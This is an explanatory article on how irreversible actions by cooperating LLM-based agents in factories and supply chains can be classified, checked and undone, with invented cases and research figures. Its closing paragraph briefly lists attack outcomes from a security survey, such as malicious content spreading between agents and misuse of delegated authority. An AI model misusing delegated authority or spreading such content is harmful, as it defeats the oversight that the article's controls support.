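# Controlling irreversible decisions by cooperating AI agents in industrial operations

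## What do cooperating agents decide in industrial operations?

Industrial operations are the day-to-day running of factories, warehouses and the supply chains that connect them. This work includes deciding how much to make, which supplier gets an order, which plant gets a scarce part and which machine takes the next job. For decades planners, buyers and dispatchers made these decisions, using software for calculations and record-keeping. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have been giving some of these decisions to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. These agents now usually run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to read instructions and write replies. Cooperating agents divide a task among themselves through messages, bids or shared records.

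Much of what these agents do is easy to correct. They can replace a bad forecast with a new one, for example. But an agent can also dispatch a truck, have a machine cut metal, or give up a delivery that the supplier then sells to someone else, and no software command can undo these actions. Controlling irreversible decisions means catching the bad ones before they take effect, while several agents act at once and no person approves each step.

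### Tool calls and the systems behind them

A language model by itself produces only text. An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for another system to do something, such as post a stock transfer. Engineers give the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the parameters it needs. The model reads its task and the current situation, then writes a call in the prescribed format. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another call.

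*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, simulates a small factory that puts wooden blocks on plates. Six modules sit around a hexagonal conveyor belt. To move a plate, an agent makes a tool call with five parameters: the edge of the hexagon, the direction of travel, the belt the plate leaves, the belt it goes to and the plate's number. A small server translates the call into the machine's own command, so the agent never deals with motors or network addresses. A call that moved a ladle of molten steel could have the same form, so the form of a tool call doesn't show how serious its effect is.

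Most companies have four kinds of system that agents can act through. A planning system turns forecasts and customer orders into quantities for each plant and week, and an agent with access can raise a production target or lower a safety stock (the reserve a plant keeps in case of surprises). The purchasing system holds the prices, quantities and dates of orders to suppliers, and an agent can use it to place an order, reschedule a delivery or exchange offers with a supplier's software. The warehouse system tracks storage bins, arrivals, inspections and forklift drivers' jobs. Plant control ranges from the software that assigns jobs to machines to the controllers that switch motors and valves. Large firms usually combine the first three in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, a shared record of stock, orders and money.

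Only plant control has a direct physical effect. A call to any of the other systems changes a record, and the physical effect follows when a driver, supplier or machine acts on that record, perhaps an hour or a week later.

*How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) describes an agent that detects trouble at a supplier, checks the stock buffers, recalculates production schedules, looks for other sources and starts the purchase. Its everyday examples include deciding which customer to serve first in a shortage and which safety stock to transfer after a jump in demand. Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, a large vendor of ERP software, so the description reflects what the industry hopes to sell, though it is fairly specific.

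### One round of bidding

A company that splits such work among several agents needs a rule for which agent does what. Smith (1980) set out the classic rule in *The Contract Net Protocol* and tried it on a simulated network of sensors that mapped vehicle traffic. Industrial researchers later took it up. In a hypothetical factory example, a round starts when a batch of 40 pump housings needs milling.

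1. The agent responsible for the batch broadcasts a task announcement and so becomes the *manager* of the task. The announcement contains a brief description of the job, the conditions a bidder must meet (a five-axis mill, say), the information a bid should contain and a deadline for bids.
2. Each machine's agent checks whether it meets the conditions and ranks the job against other announcements. Once its machine is idle, it picks a job and sends a bid: ready now, right cutter loaded, nine hours' work.
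3. The manager ranks the bids as they come in. If one is good enough, the manager awards the job at once, without waiting for the deadline. Otherwise it takes the best bid at the deadline or announces the job again. The winner becomes the *contractor*.
4. The contractor does the work and reports, in stages or at the end. It may also split the job and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in its turn.
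5. If plans change, the manager sends a termination message. The contractor then stops the job and everything it has subcontracted.

No agent is permanently a manager or a contractor, and no central computer holds the plan. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the job again.

Some of Smith's design choices matter more in a factory than they did for his sensors. Bids are binding, and an agent may have several outstanding, so it can win more jobs than it can start at once. Smith let these jobs queue and accepted the delay because letting agents refuse awards would have required extra messages. He also considered timing uncritical because a late bid leads at worst to a poorer choice of contractor. The termination message is a bigger problem for a mill, since it stops the cutter but does not undo the cuts already made in the housings.

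Smith wrote that the protocol fits best when a problem breaks down into relatively independent subtasks with little need for global information. Two agents that draw on the same stock do not have independent subtasks, and ranking their bids one at a time does not change that.

### Self-organising agents and central orchestrators

Contract Net lets agents organise themselves. The opposite arrangement uses a central orchestrator, an agent that sees the whole system, assigns tasks and collects results. Bartels, Komesker and colleagues, some of them at Volkswagen, describe the usual trade-off in *Dependable Cyber-Physical Matrix Production Systems utilizing Holonic Multi-Agent Systems*. Central control can find the best plan for the whole plant, but it scales poorly and has a single point of failure. Agents that decide locally respond fast and are easy to add, but their combined behaviour may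 become unstable and make the plant as a whole perform worse.

Bartels and colleagues combine the two in their own design, which they tested only in simulation. The ERP system supplies the day's production programme. Agents at factory level split it into plans for stations and then for single machines, and each level rearranges its own work when something falls behind schedule. The design is built from what engineers call holons, units that run themselves within limits set by the larger unit they belong to.

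Köhle and colleagues compared three ways of running the wooden-block factory: with an orchestrator, with peers that message one another, and with a single agent in charge of every module. They tested each arrangement ten times on each of nine tasks. All three succeeded every time on the five simplest orders, but their results differed when there were faults. In one task, a stretch of conveyor reported success although the plate had not moved. The orchestrator found a way around it in all ten runs, the peers in five, and the single agent in four. In another task, one assembly module held only defective blocks. The single agent coped in all ten runs, the peers in nine, and the orchestrator in two. In its failed runs, the orchestrator went back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out.

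With only ten runs, a difference of five against four means nothing, though ten against two probably does. The figures also come from one mid-sized language model and from a conveyor layout that, as Köhle and colleagues concede, puts the peers at a disadvantage. The simulation also left out the sensor noise and network delays of a real plant. So the percentages can't be used to estimate failure rates in a plant. It seems likely, though, that in real plants too the form of coordination affects which faults agents miss, and that no form is best at catching all of them.

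### What language models changed

Researchers studied agents in manufacturing long before language models. Work on holons goes back to the early 1990s, and *The MAS4AI framework for human-centered agile and smart manufacturing* (2023) cites two decades of designs in which agents settle production schedules by auction. These older agents followed rules and message formats that engineers had fixed in advance, so they had no rule for a fault that nobody had foreseen. The technology was still unfinished in 2023, when the MAS4AI prototype was in industrial trials and had no final evaluation.

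Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, compared 88 publications on industrial agents that run on language models and similar systems with an earlier review of 145 publications on conventional agents and digital twins (computer models that mirror a real plant). In the newer literature, the share of publications showing interaction with people was 37 percentage points higher, and the share dealing with uncertainty was 35 points higher. The share showing negotiation was 39 points lower, at only three of the 88. Planning made up 36% of the purposes in the older literature and 6.5% in the newer. Henkel and colleagues suspect that the models' unreliability is one reason, since their output sometimes contains made-up facts and may differ when the same question is repeated.

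They also warn that the two sets of publications differ in scope, and that a count of what researchers report does not measure what agents can do. The shift is still plausible, because a language model can interpret a maintenance log, a haulier's e-mail or a fault that appears on no list, and can plan a sequence of tool calls that no engineer specified. However, language models are less predictable than older agents. Those agents negotiated rigidly, but each bid and award put an explicit commitment on record, which a free-form conversation between two language models may not do.

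Keeping calculations out of the language model can restore some predictability. OMP (2026), a Belgian vendor of planning software, sells agents that take a planner's question in plain language and pass the calculations to conventional optimisation engines.

### What companies run, and what remains a pilot

Vendors report large numbers of agents. Hagen Heubach, who runs marketing for supply chain software at SAP, reports that a maker of agricultural equipment has deployed more than 1,000. Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0*, from March 2026, presents the company's own logistics as a showcase, where Microsoft wants to operate over 100 agents by the end of 2026. Slides on the website of the logistics company DHL, apparently Microsoft's, list more than 70 "agents & apps", so it is unclear how many of these are agents in a strict sense.

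The number of agents is also a poor indicator of their authority. Microsoft's CargoPilot agent weighs routes, costs and carbon and recommends a shipment. At Bekaert, a steel-wire company, planners use OMP's agents to compare scenarios with the current plan. Both advise, according to the companies' own descriptions. OMP lets each customer choose what an agent may decide, execute or escalate (pass to a person or a higher authority before acting). Customers could therefore give agents more authority, but OMP's announcement gives no example of this.

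Heubach claims that agents cut scrap by 55% and inventory by 20 to 30%, but he gives no baseline and names no plant. In the same article, he says that 90% of AI use cases are still in pilot mode. This second claim deserves more trust, if only because he is a marketing chief and has no reason to invent it.

Surveys are somewhat closer to independent evidence, although the firms behind them sell advice on the subject. *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*, published by MHL News, reports on a survey of 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries by the consultancy Capgemini. Of their organisations, 22% had piloted or implemented agents in the supply chain, up from 16% in 2025, though this category includes short trials as well as live systems. Over the same period, the share expecting fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25%. 84% want people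 to keep the authority to validate an AI system's decisions.

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 17% of organisations were redesigning their processes around AI right away, while the other 83% were moving more gradually. Snigdha Dewal, an analyst at Gartner, blames the old systems that companies put AI into more than the technology itself.

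Three quarters of the 88 publications that Henkel and colleagues reviewed describe prototypes and early validation, and eight come near deployment. Only seven concern logistics and supply chains. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) had agents plan and run processes on a physical modular production system as a first proof of concept. In October 2026, *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) still listed changing environments, physical constraints and strict reliability requirements as obstacles to putting general-purpose agents straight into factories.

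The review may understate what companies run. Its search ended in September 2025, before a year of much stronger models, and Henkel and colleagues point out that firms often keep working systems confidential. Still, none of the figures above counts actions that agents carry out without a person's approval, which would be the more useful measure. Some large companies use agents that advise. Some may also use agents that move stock or change orders by themselves, but the public evidence for this is thin and comes mostly from vendors.

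### The sceptics' case

A director at Wiliot argues in TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn’t run your supply chain* that agents should stay advisers. Supply chains are physical, and an agent has only records of them. A sudden rise in stock may reflect a promotion that few people in the company know about. A buyer may tolerate a late supplier because of a delicate negotiation. Suppliers, carriers and retailers all keep their own data, so no model, however capable, has all of it. The director proposes continuously sensing goods as they move, which is Wiliot's business.

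The source of this claim has an obvious interest in it, but other sources also show that a plant's records can differ from what is happening on the floor. Zee News' *From manufacturing challenge to SAP-recognized AI innovation*, which also promotes a consultancy's agent, gives an everyday example in which a part counts as stock while it waits to be inspected or put away, though production cannot use it yet. Gieger and Metzger, who favour more autonomy, grant that dispatchers and shift managers know things that may never have been written down. The conveyor fault in the simulated factory is the clearest example, because a machine reported a movement that never happened.

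Human planners work from the same faulty records, so incomplete information is a reason to prefer them only if they can find out what the records miss. They can, because they can walk to the shelf, ring the supplier or overhear that a promotion is coming. Better data can give an agent some of this information. When Köhle and colleagues gave the single agent a running account of where everything stood, its success across all tasks rose from 88% to 93%. On the conveyor fault, it rose from two runs in ten to four, so the agent still failed in most runs, and with so few runs the improvement may be luck. The Wiliot director accepts that contained environments will automate quickly. The objection is strongest in the supply chain outside them, where an agent acts on goods that no sensor tracks.

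### An invented case: the castings at plant B

The danger also remains when records are accurate. In the following invented case, every record is correct when an agent reads it.

Plant B uses 100 castings a week. At the start of week 1 it holds 400, and it expects 400 more at the start of week 2. A stock agent sends 300 of B's castings to plant A, leaving enough to last until the delivery. Meanwhile, a purchasing agent accepts a discount from the supplier for moving that delivery to the start of week 5. This would also work on its own, because B's original 400 castings would last through week 4.

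The table gives the castings available at plant B at the start of each week, after the transfer and any delivery due.

| Decisions in force | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 700 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Transfer only | 100 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Later delivery only | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Either decision alone would leave Plant B supplied, but the two together stop it for weeks 2 to 4. Plant A machines the castings on day 3, and the supplier resells the delivery slot on day 5.

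## What makes an operational decision irreversible?

On day 2 of the invented castings case, both mistakes at plant B were still easy to correct. Plant A could have sent the 300 castings back, and the supplier could have returned the delivery to its old slot. By day 6 it was too late for either, although neither agent had done anything in between. The tool call alone therefore doesn't show whether someone can still undo a decision, because that also depends on what others have done since.

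### Restoration and compensation

*Restoration* brings back the earlier state exactly, as when an agent raises a safety stock from 200 to 500 by mistake and resets it to 200 before anyone uses the wrong figure. *Compensation* is a later action that offsets an effect but leaves a cost or difference, such as paying €150 to cancel a truck booked by mistake. An action is *irreversible* when whoever took it can neither restore the earlier state nor adequately compensate for the effects with the means available. The *undo window* is the time after an action when restoration or cheap compensation is still possible.

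These ideas come from database research. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a transaction as a group of changes that either all happen or none do. Until a transaction commits (takes effect, so that others may rely on it), the system can discard it without a trace. Afterwards, only a further transaction can alter its effects. If a company has underpaid someone, for example, it makes a second payment. Gray compared this to bookkeeping, where accountants correct a wrong entry by adding another instead of erasing it. He called actions that nobody can undo "real" actions, and gave operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. Operating a milling machine would also fit this category.

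Agents add a complication because they have their own memory. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always restore the agent's memory to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the changes in the world. An agent reset to Monday forgets the order it placed on Tuesday, but the supplier still has that order. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found rollback mechanisms in only 27 of 435 works, including those that correct an agent's memory or a half-finished workflow. Mechanisms that undo outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still.

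### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

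A company with good logs may still be unable to reverse a decision, because a log provides only a record of the earlier state. In the castings case, the ERP system shows that plant B held 400 castings before the transfer, but the stock agent may lack the authority to send a forklift driver at plant A to reload them.

It is less clear who counts as an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi tested files, databases and web browsers, and they do not discuss agents that share a factory. Another agent in the same company can reasonably be counted as an outsider if the first agent can't reverse the other's actions. For example, if one agent changes a recorded stock level and a purchasing agent places an order based on it, restoring the old level would not cancel the order.

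### Five classes and four

Waghmare and Sufi build a scale of five classes from these requirements, with a suggested policy for each class. The plant examples in the table are not theirs.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example from a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act | Reading a stock level |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Changing a reorder point between two planning runs |
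| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a truck with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | Moving pallets to another hall |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act autonomously | Telling a supplier about a shortage |

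If an action has several effects, the one hardest to undo determines its class. An action that the classifier does not recognise goes into R4. The class applies only if the call works as requested, so it does not cover a conveyor that reports success without moving the plate.

The scale was made for software tools and needs adapting for a factory. R3 includes changes to physical state in general, so a plant that followed the policy literally would ask a person before every forklift trip. The plant would have to divide R3 further, probably by the cost of undoing each change.

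Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. An *idempotent* action, such as reading a file, leaves the world unchanged. A *reversible* action has an exact inverse; creating a file, for example, can be undone by deleting it. A *compensable* action has no exact inverse, but some further action leads to an acceptable state. An *irreversible* action has no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. These classes correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. Actions in R3 would be compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost of recovery.

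"Read-only" would be a safer label than "idempotent" for the harmless class. In computing, an idempotent action is usually one that has the same result whether a program runs it once or twice. Zhai and colleagues give this as their formal condition, although they also require that the world stay unchanged. Setting a reorder point to 500 meets the formal condition, since doing it twice still gives 500, but it can trigger a purchase.

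The two scales also disagree about messages. Zhai and colleagues call a sent e-mail compensable because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery system for agents that operate screen interfaces, likewise holds that a cancellation message can offset a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi classify intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message. Each view suits some messages. A correction largely repairs an e-mail that gives the wrong delivery date, provided it arrives before anyone acts on the date, but it does not help when an e-mail has told a supplier how badly the company needs its parts. Supply chain agents send both kinds of e-mail with the same tool, so any single class assigned to the tool will be wrong for one of them.

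### The cost principle

Zhai and colleagues use their classes to work out what a change of plan costs. An agent has carried out a series of actions under its original instructions when a revision arrives. For each action that conflicts with the revised instructions, their *irreversibility cost principle* gives the consequence:

- An idempotent action costs nothing to undo.
- A reversible action costs as much as its inverse, which is usually little.
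- A compensable action costs as much as its compensation. This cost is above zero, and no algorithm can avoid it.
- After an irreversible action, the agent cannot fully satisfy the revised instructions.

The total cost of adapting is the cost of compensation plus the value of abandoned work:

*adaptation cost = C*<sub>comp</sub> *+ C*<sub>waste</sub>

Suppose an agent has to deliver 300 castings machined as variant X. It checks the stock, moves the job up the schedule and books a truck for tomorrow. After a mill finishes the first 40, the customer asks for all 300 as variant Y instead, which takes longer to machine. The stock check leaves nothing to undo, one call moves the job back down the schedule, and cancelling the truck costs €150. But even a much better language model couldn't turn the 40 finished castings into variant Y, so the agent can deliver at most 260 from this batch, and the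 milling hours are lost.

The principle follows from the definitions of the classes, so no experiment can refute it, and its usefulness depends on whether the actions are classified correctly. The cost of a compensable action can't fall to zero, but a good planner may still reduce it, for instance by giving the truck to another load. Better planning can also prevent an action whose cost it couldn't remove afterwards. For example, the planner could have asked the customer to confirm the variant before the mill started. Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of change: put irreversible steps later, add cancellation functions to tools and make actions reversible by default.

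One of their corollaries does not hold in general. They define ρ as the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and claim that in a series of *n* actions, at least (1 − ρ)·*n* on average will have unavoidable costs. But ρ doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. If half of an agent's tools are irreversible but nine tenths of its calls only read stock levels, at most a tenth of its actions can have such costs, while the formula predicts at least half. A plant should therefore calculate ρ from the agent's calls rather than its tools.

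Zhai and colleagues also varied when a revision arrived, in 8,400 simulated runs with a scripted stand-in for the language model. The tasks were planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. Their method goes back only as far as the earliest conflicting action. When the revision came before any compensable or irreversible action, neither this method nor starting again from scratch discarded any finished steps. Just after the first such action, their method discarded 0.49 steps on average, compared with 5.33 for starting again. The averages were 1.28 and 6.67 late in the task, and 2.10 and 7.67 after the last such action.

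These figures don't measure euros or machine hours. The direction of the effect should carry over to a plant, and the simulation may understate the problem because its undo windows closed only when the agent took steps. In a supply chain, they also close while the agent does nothing.

### Time, reliance and authority

In some delivery contracts, a delivery can become more expensive to cancel as its date approaches. A scheduling agreement is a long-running contract under which a buyer sends a supplier a rolling list of deliveries. SAP's software can divide this list into three zones. The nearest deliveries are in the *firm zone*. They are fully binding, and a buyer who cancels one may have to pay for both production and materials. In the *trade-off zone*, the supplier may already buy materials, but can charge only for those if the buyer cancels. Deliveries further ahead, in the *planning zone*,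 are forecasts.

In SAP's example, the firm zone covers the next 30 days and the trade-off zone ends after 60. Suppose an agent schedules 400 castings for delivery in 75 days, and materials cost €20 and production €30 per casting. The tool call for cancelling is always the same, but cancelling is free only in the first 15 days. From then until day 45 it can cost up to €8,000, and after that up to €20,000.

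The zones are a proxy for what the supplier has done because of the order. Fair Wear's *A quick reference tool* (2020), guidance from an organisation that works on labour conditions in the garment industry, bases payment more directly on what the supplier has done. It lists, in six stages, the minimum that a clothing brand should pay if it cancels an order. If the factory has bought fabric that it can't use for other orders, the brand should cover the fabric. Once sewing has started, the brand should pay for the whole order. Even if the factory has bought nothing, the brand should pay for lost working time if the cancellation leaves a gap in production. SAP's planning zone has no such charge, so a cancellation that is free for the buyer may still cost the supplier money.

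Fair Wear's list is advice, but some suppliers put similar rules into their contracts. igus, a German maker of plastic machine parts, requires customers who end an agreement for their own reasons to buy finished goods at the agreed price and to pay for unfinished ones. Suppliers can also use software to catch late changes. SAP's *Tolerance checks for scheduling agreement releases in the sales process* (2025) describes a tool that compares each new delivery list with the previous one and can monitor a negotiated "frozen zone". The supplier can use the results to object or to ask the buyer to pay for special transport.

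Others can rely only on what they have received. In another example from SAP, a planning run in week 1 schedules 100 pieces, and the company sends this figure to the supplier. A new run in week 2 lowers it to 80, but the company doesn't send the change. When the delivery becomes firm in week 3, the system can fix it at 100, the last figure the supplier received. An agent can therefore revise a plan freely before sending it, but once the plan is sent, a correction made only in the agent's own system doesn't change the figure the supplier is relying on.

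Whether an agent can reverse a decision also depends on its authority. If a company lets an agent place orders but not cancel them, the agent can't reverse an order itself, but a buyer with permission to cancel can. The company could remove this irreversibility by changing the agent's permissions.

With payments, the authority to reverse a decision lies outside the company. European payment law generally bars a payer from revoking a payment order once the payer's bank has received it. According to SAP's documentation for banks, the bank can still try to recall a duplicate or technically incorrect euro transfer within 10 bank working days of settlement, but the recall can fail if the recipient does not agree. The European Payments Council's *Guidance on Reason Codes for SCT R-transactions* (2024) gives the recipient's bank 15 banking business days to answer a recall. A company that paid an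 invoice twice could therefore wait about five weeks before learning that it will not get the money back.

### Nine industrial actions

The table below applies these ideas to common actions. Its entries are typical estimates, which each plant would have to replace with the terms of its own contracts. Releasing a batch means quality control clears goods for use or shipment.

| Action | Undo window | Means of recovery | What remains |
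|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a reorder point | Until the next planning run reads it | Write the old value back | Nothing |
| Transferring stock, before dispatch | Until the truck leaves | Cancel the transfer and put the goods back | Some handling work, perhaps a truck fee |
| Transferring stock, after dispatch | Until the receiving plant uses the goods | Ship them back | Freight, and days when neither plant can use them |
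| Moving a delivery date, before the supplier reassigns capacity | Until the supplier gives the slot away | Ask for the old date | The supplier's replanning work |
| Moving a delivery date, after the supplier reassigns capacity | None for the old slot | Buy elsewhere, or pay for an extra shift or express freight | Higher cost, and often late parts |
| Machining a part | Until the cut begins | Rework it if possible, otherwise make a new one | Lost material and machine time |
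| Releasing a batch | Until the goods leave the site | Block the stock; after shipment, recall it | Recall costs, and any units already used |
| Paying a supplier | Usually until the bank receives the order | Cancel before then; afterwards, request a recall | Delay, or the whole sum if the recipient refuses |
| Disclosing a shortage | Until someone reads the message | None after that | The other firm's knowledge, and perhaps higher prices |

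In most rows, a decision can no longer be reversed once a driver, a supplier, another plant or a planning program has acted. The agent may not find out when this happens. For example, a supplier has no particular reason to tell a buyer that it has sold the slot the buyer gave up. Unless the other side has promised to keep an option open until a certain date, the agent can only estimate how long it has to change the decision.

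### Irreversible is not the same as serious

If a mill cuts a €50 casting wrongly, the mistake is irreversible but the loss is small. By contrast, if an agent orders €3 million of unneeded steel for delivery in 90 days, the company can reverse the mistake for 30 days by cancelling free of charge under the zones above. But if no one notices the mistake, it could use up the company's cash.

For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi keep the two properties apart and do not intend their classes to replace judgments of severity. If a plant required approval for every irreversible action and checked no reversible ones, a person would have to approve each of the thousands of cuts a mill makes in a day, while the steel order would go through unseen. Irreversibility determines when a check has to take place, because checking an irreversible action afterwards is too late. How thorough the check should be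 depends mainly on severity. The steel order needs a thorough check, which the company has a month to complete.

### When undoing does harm

An agent that discovers a mistake within the undo window may still be wrong to reverse it. Suppose plant A has 50 castings and has ordered 300 more for next week. Plant B then transfers 300 castings to it by mistake, which brings its stock to 350. Plant A's purchasing agent cancels the order because this is plenty. Someone at plant B then notices the mistake and has the 300 castings sent back. Plant B has its original stock again, but plant A has 50 castings and no delivery coming, so it is worse off than if the transfer had never happened.

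Database researchers have also faced this problem. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call a transaction *dependent* if it has read data that another transaction wrote. If the system removes the earlier transaction, the dependent one has used data that no longer exist. Removing the dependent transaction too may affect others that read its data, and the reversals can spread uncontrollably. Many databases prevent this by hiding a transaction's changes until it commits. But other transactions must then wait, which is unreasonable when a process takes days, and hiding changes doesn't help when a committed change turns out to be wrong.

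Their solution compensates for the mistaken transaction and leaves the dependent ones in place. The result has to be consistent, but it may differ from what would have happened without the mistake. In their example, a customer returns goods after the sale has already triggered a replacement order to the supplier. Whether to cancel that order depends on company policy. Similarly, the company could leave the castings at plant A and find others for plant B, or send them back and reinstate plant A's order if the supplier still can.

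To choose well, the company has to know who has relied on the change. Gray describes an early proposal to record all such dependencies so that everyone affected could be sent a correction. It attracted few followers, partly because the amount of dependency information grows exponentially. Without this information, a company can restore the earlier state and miss the damage. When Waghmare and Sufi deleted a mistaken database table, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but the deletion had also removed a row that someone else had added since.

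A person who presses an undo button may not see this risk. *Task-State Governance* proposes a preview that shows which steps the system would reverse and which it cannot. In a plant, the preview would also need to list the decisions other agents have made since the mistake, and that list would be much harder to compile.

### Is everything irreversible?

A sceptic could object that no action can be completely undone. When the agent corrected a safety stock from 500 back to 200, time had passed, the machines had used electricity, and the log had two more entries. If every action is irreversible, the classes are useless for deciding which actions to check.

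The premise is true, but the classes are still useful because restoration always means restoring a chosen part of the world. When Waghmare and Sufi tested whether an agent could restore a database, they compared its tables and rows and ignored the layout of the file on disk. A planner who restores a safety stock cares about the next order quantity and can ignore the log. Reversibility can also be a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a system for blocking risky tool calls, traces this view to earlier machine learning work in which researchers estimated how likely or difficult it would be to return to an earlier state. In the table above, the remaining effects range from nothing to a whole payment, and a company can base its rules on their size.

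The objection is stronger when it concerns who draws the boundary. In Waghmare and Sufi's R2, the remaining difference has to be acceptable only to the one who acted, not to the other people affected. A buyer can cancel a distant delivery free of charge and class the decision as fully reversible, while the supplier's workers stand idle through an unpaid shift.

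## How can decisions that are sound one by one fail together?

In the castings case, each decision would have passed a check on its own, but together they stopped plant B for three weeks. Cooperating agents can cause this kind of failure in at least four ways: acting on outdated records, relying on each other's provisional messages, committing the same spare stock twice, or amplifying the variation in each other's orders.

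### Outdated records

Agents can each make a sound decision from the record they read and still cause damage together, because the record may change before an agent acts on it. Suppose a maintenance agent reads at 8:00 that a heat-treatment furnace is free until noon, then spends half an hour arranging a technician and spare parts. At 8:10 a scheduling agent loads an urgent batch of gears into the furnace. At 8:30 the maintenance agent, still relying on the 8:00 record, starts the cool-down and ruins the gears.

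*CoAgent* (2026) describes how such interleaved reading and writing causes errors when agents work on shared files and settings. It proposes that an agent search its own history for the few actions that relied on the outdated value and redo only those. This works for a settings file, but the maintenance agent can't repeat the heat treatment on gears that are already scrap.

Agents can also overwrite each other's work. In a test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same shared entry and the system kept whatever arrived last. Agents silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials. The test was small and had all four agents write to one place, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. ERP systems usually lock a record while someone edits it, but the notes and plans that agents share are at greater risk of being overwritten. According to *S-Bus*, three common multi-agent toolkits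 (LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI) have no rules about which agent may write to a shared record.

Databases commonly guard against outdated readings by checking, when a program saves a change, whether anything the program read has changed since. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested this kind of check on agents that handle support tickets. In three sessions, or 3% of those in that part of the test, one agent wrote a ticket, a second agent read it and handed the case on, and the first agent then revised the ticket. The check never ran, because the second agent had saved nothing. It would also not run if a stock agent only told another agent "plant B has 400 castings".

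### Provisional messages

An up-to-date message can still mislead if the sender hasn't decided yet. Suppose a sales agent tells a scheduling agent that a customer "could get 200 pump housings on Friday". The scheduling agent postpones another job to make room, and a shipping agent books a truck. But the sales agent was only comparing options, and an hour later it offers the Friday slot to a different customer, who needs a different variant. By then the mill has cut 60 housings to the first customer's drawing.

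Agents using Contract Net are unlikely to mistake an idea for a promise, because bids are binding and awards are made separately. In free text, the difference may depend on a single word such as "could".

More discussion doesn't necessarily help. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) examines groups of agents that improve an answer together over several rounds. The agents may agree in one round and disagree in the next, and without a suitable protocol nobody can tell a passing agreement from a stable one. Many systems stop after a fixed number of rounds. If two planning agents settle on Friday as the date in the last permitted round, the shipping agent gets a date that one more round might have changed. A protocol that marks when the agents have committed to an answer would help, as long as every agent waits for that mark.

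### A limit that no agent owns

Plant B would have run out of castings even with fresh records and firm decisions. If neither agent had done anything, the plant would have started week 4 with 500 castings. It needs 100 that week, so it had 400 to spare. The transfer takes away 300 and the later delivery takes away 400. Let *x* be 1 if the transfer goes ahead and *y* be 1 if the delivery moves, and let each be 0 otherwise. The plant can work through week 4 only if

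500 − 300*x* − 400*y* ≥ 100.

The transfer alone leaves 200 castings and the later delivery alone leaves 100, so either is fine by itself. Together they leave a shortage of 200, because both agents had counted on the same 400 spare castings. The inequality is an example of a *joint constraint*, a condition that the combined decisions of all agents must satisfy.

Database researchers call this failure *write skew*. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), following earlier work by Berenson and colleagues, defines it as a committed state that breaks a constraint on data changed by several simultaneous transactions, when none of them could have broken it alone. It is easy to miss because the agents change different records. The stock agent changed a stock level and the purchasing agent changed a delivery date, so a check for edits to the same record would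 find no conflict.

The same work proves that its framework for agents never reaches such a state. However, the proof covers only constraints written into the framework. If nobody has entered the rule that plant B needs 100 castings every week, the framework can't enforce it.

Money can run out in the same way as castings. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes a team of agents with a shared budget of runs. Each agent has good reasons for the runs it uses, but no agent is responsible for the total, and the team uses about three times its budget. In a purchasing department, five agents with a limit of €50,000 each could together spend €250,000 without breaking a rule, even if the department has only €100,000.

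A more capable language model would not necessarily avoid this. *Global Coherence* proves that an agent can guarantee a valid action exactly when some action is valid in every situation that looks the same to it. The purchasing agent can't see whether the stock agent is about to send 300 castings away. Accepting the discount is safe if the castings stay, but stops the plant if they go. Declining is safe in both cases, so the agent could guarantee plant B's supply, but only by declining every discount of this kind. To do better, it needs information about the stock agent's plans, which it can't get by reasoning harder about its own.

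### Faults and attacks

None of these cases involved an attacker, although much of the research on agents that fail together assumes one. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, traces attacks from where they enter a system to the damage they do. It sorts the damage into seven groups, including the spread of malicious content between agents, leaks of confidential information, misuse of delegated authority and loss of service. It counts lower accuracy or a gradual drift in behaviour as a security failure only if that change violates a stated protected property.

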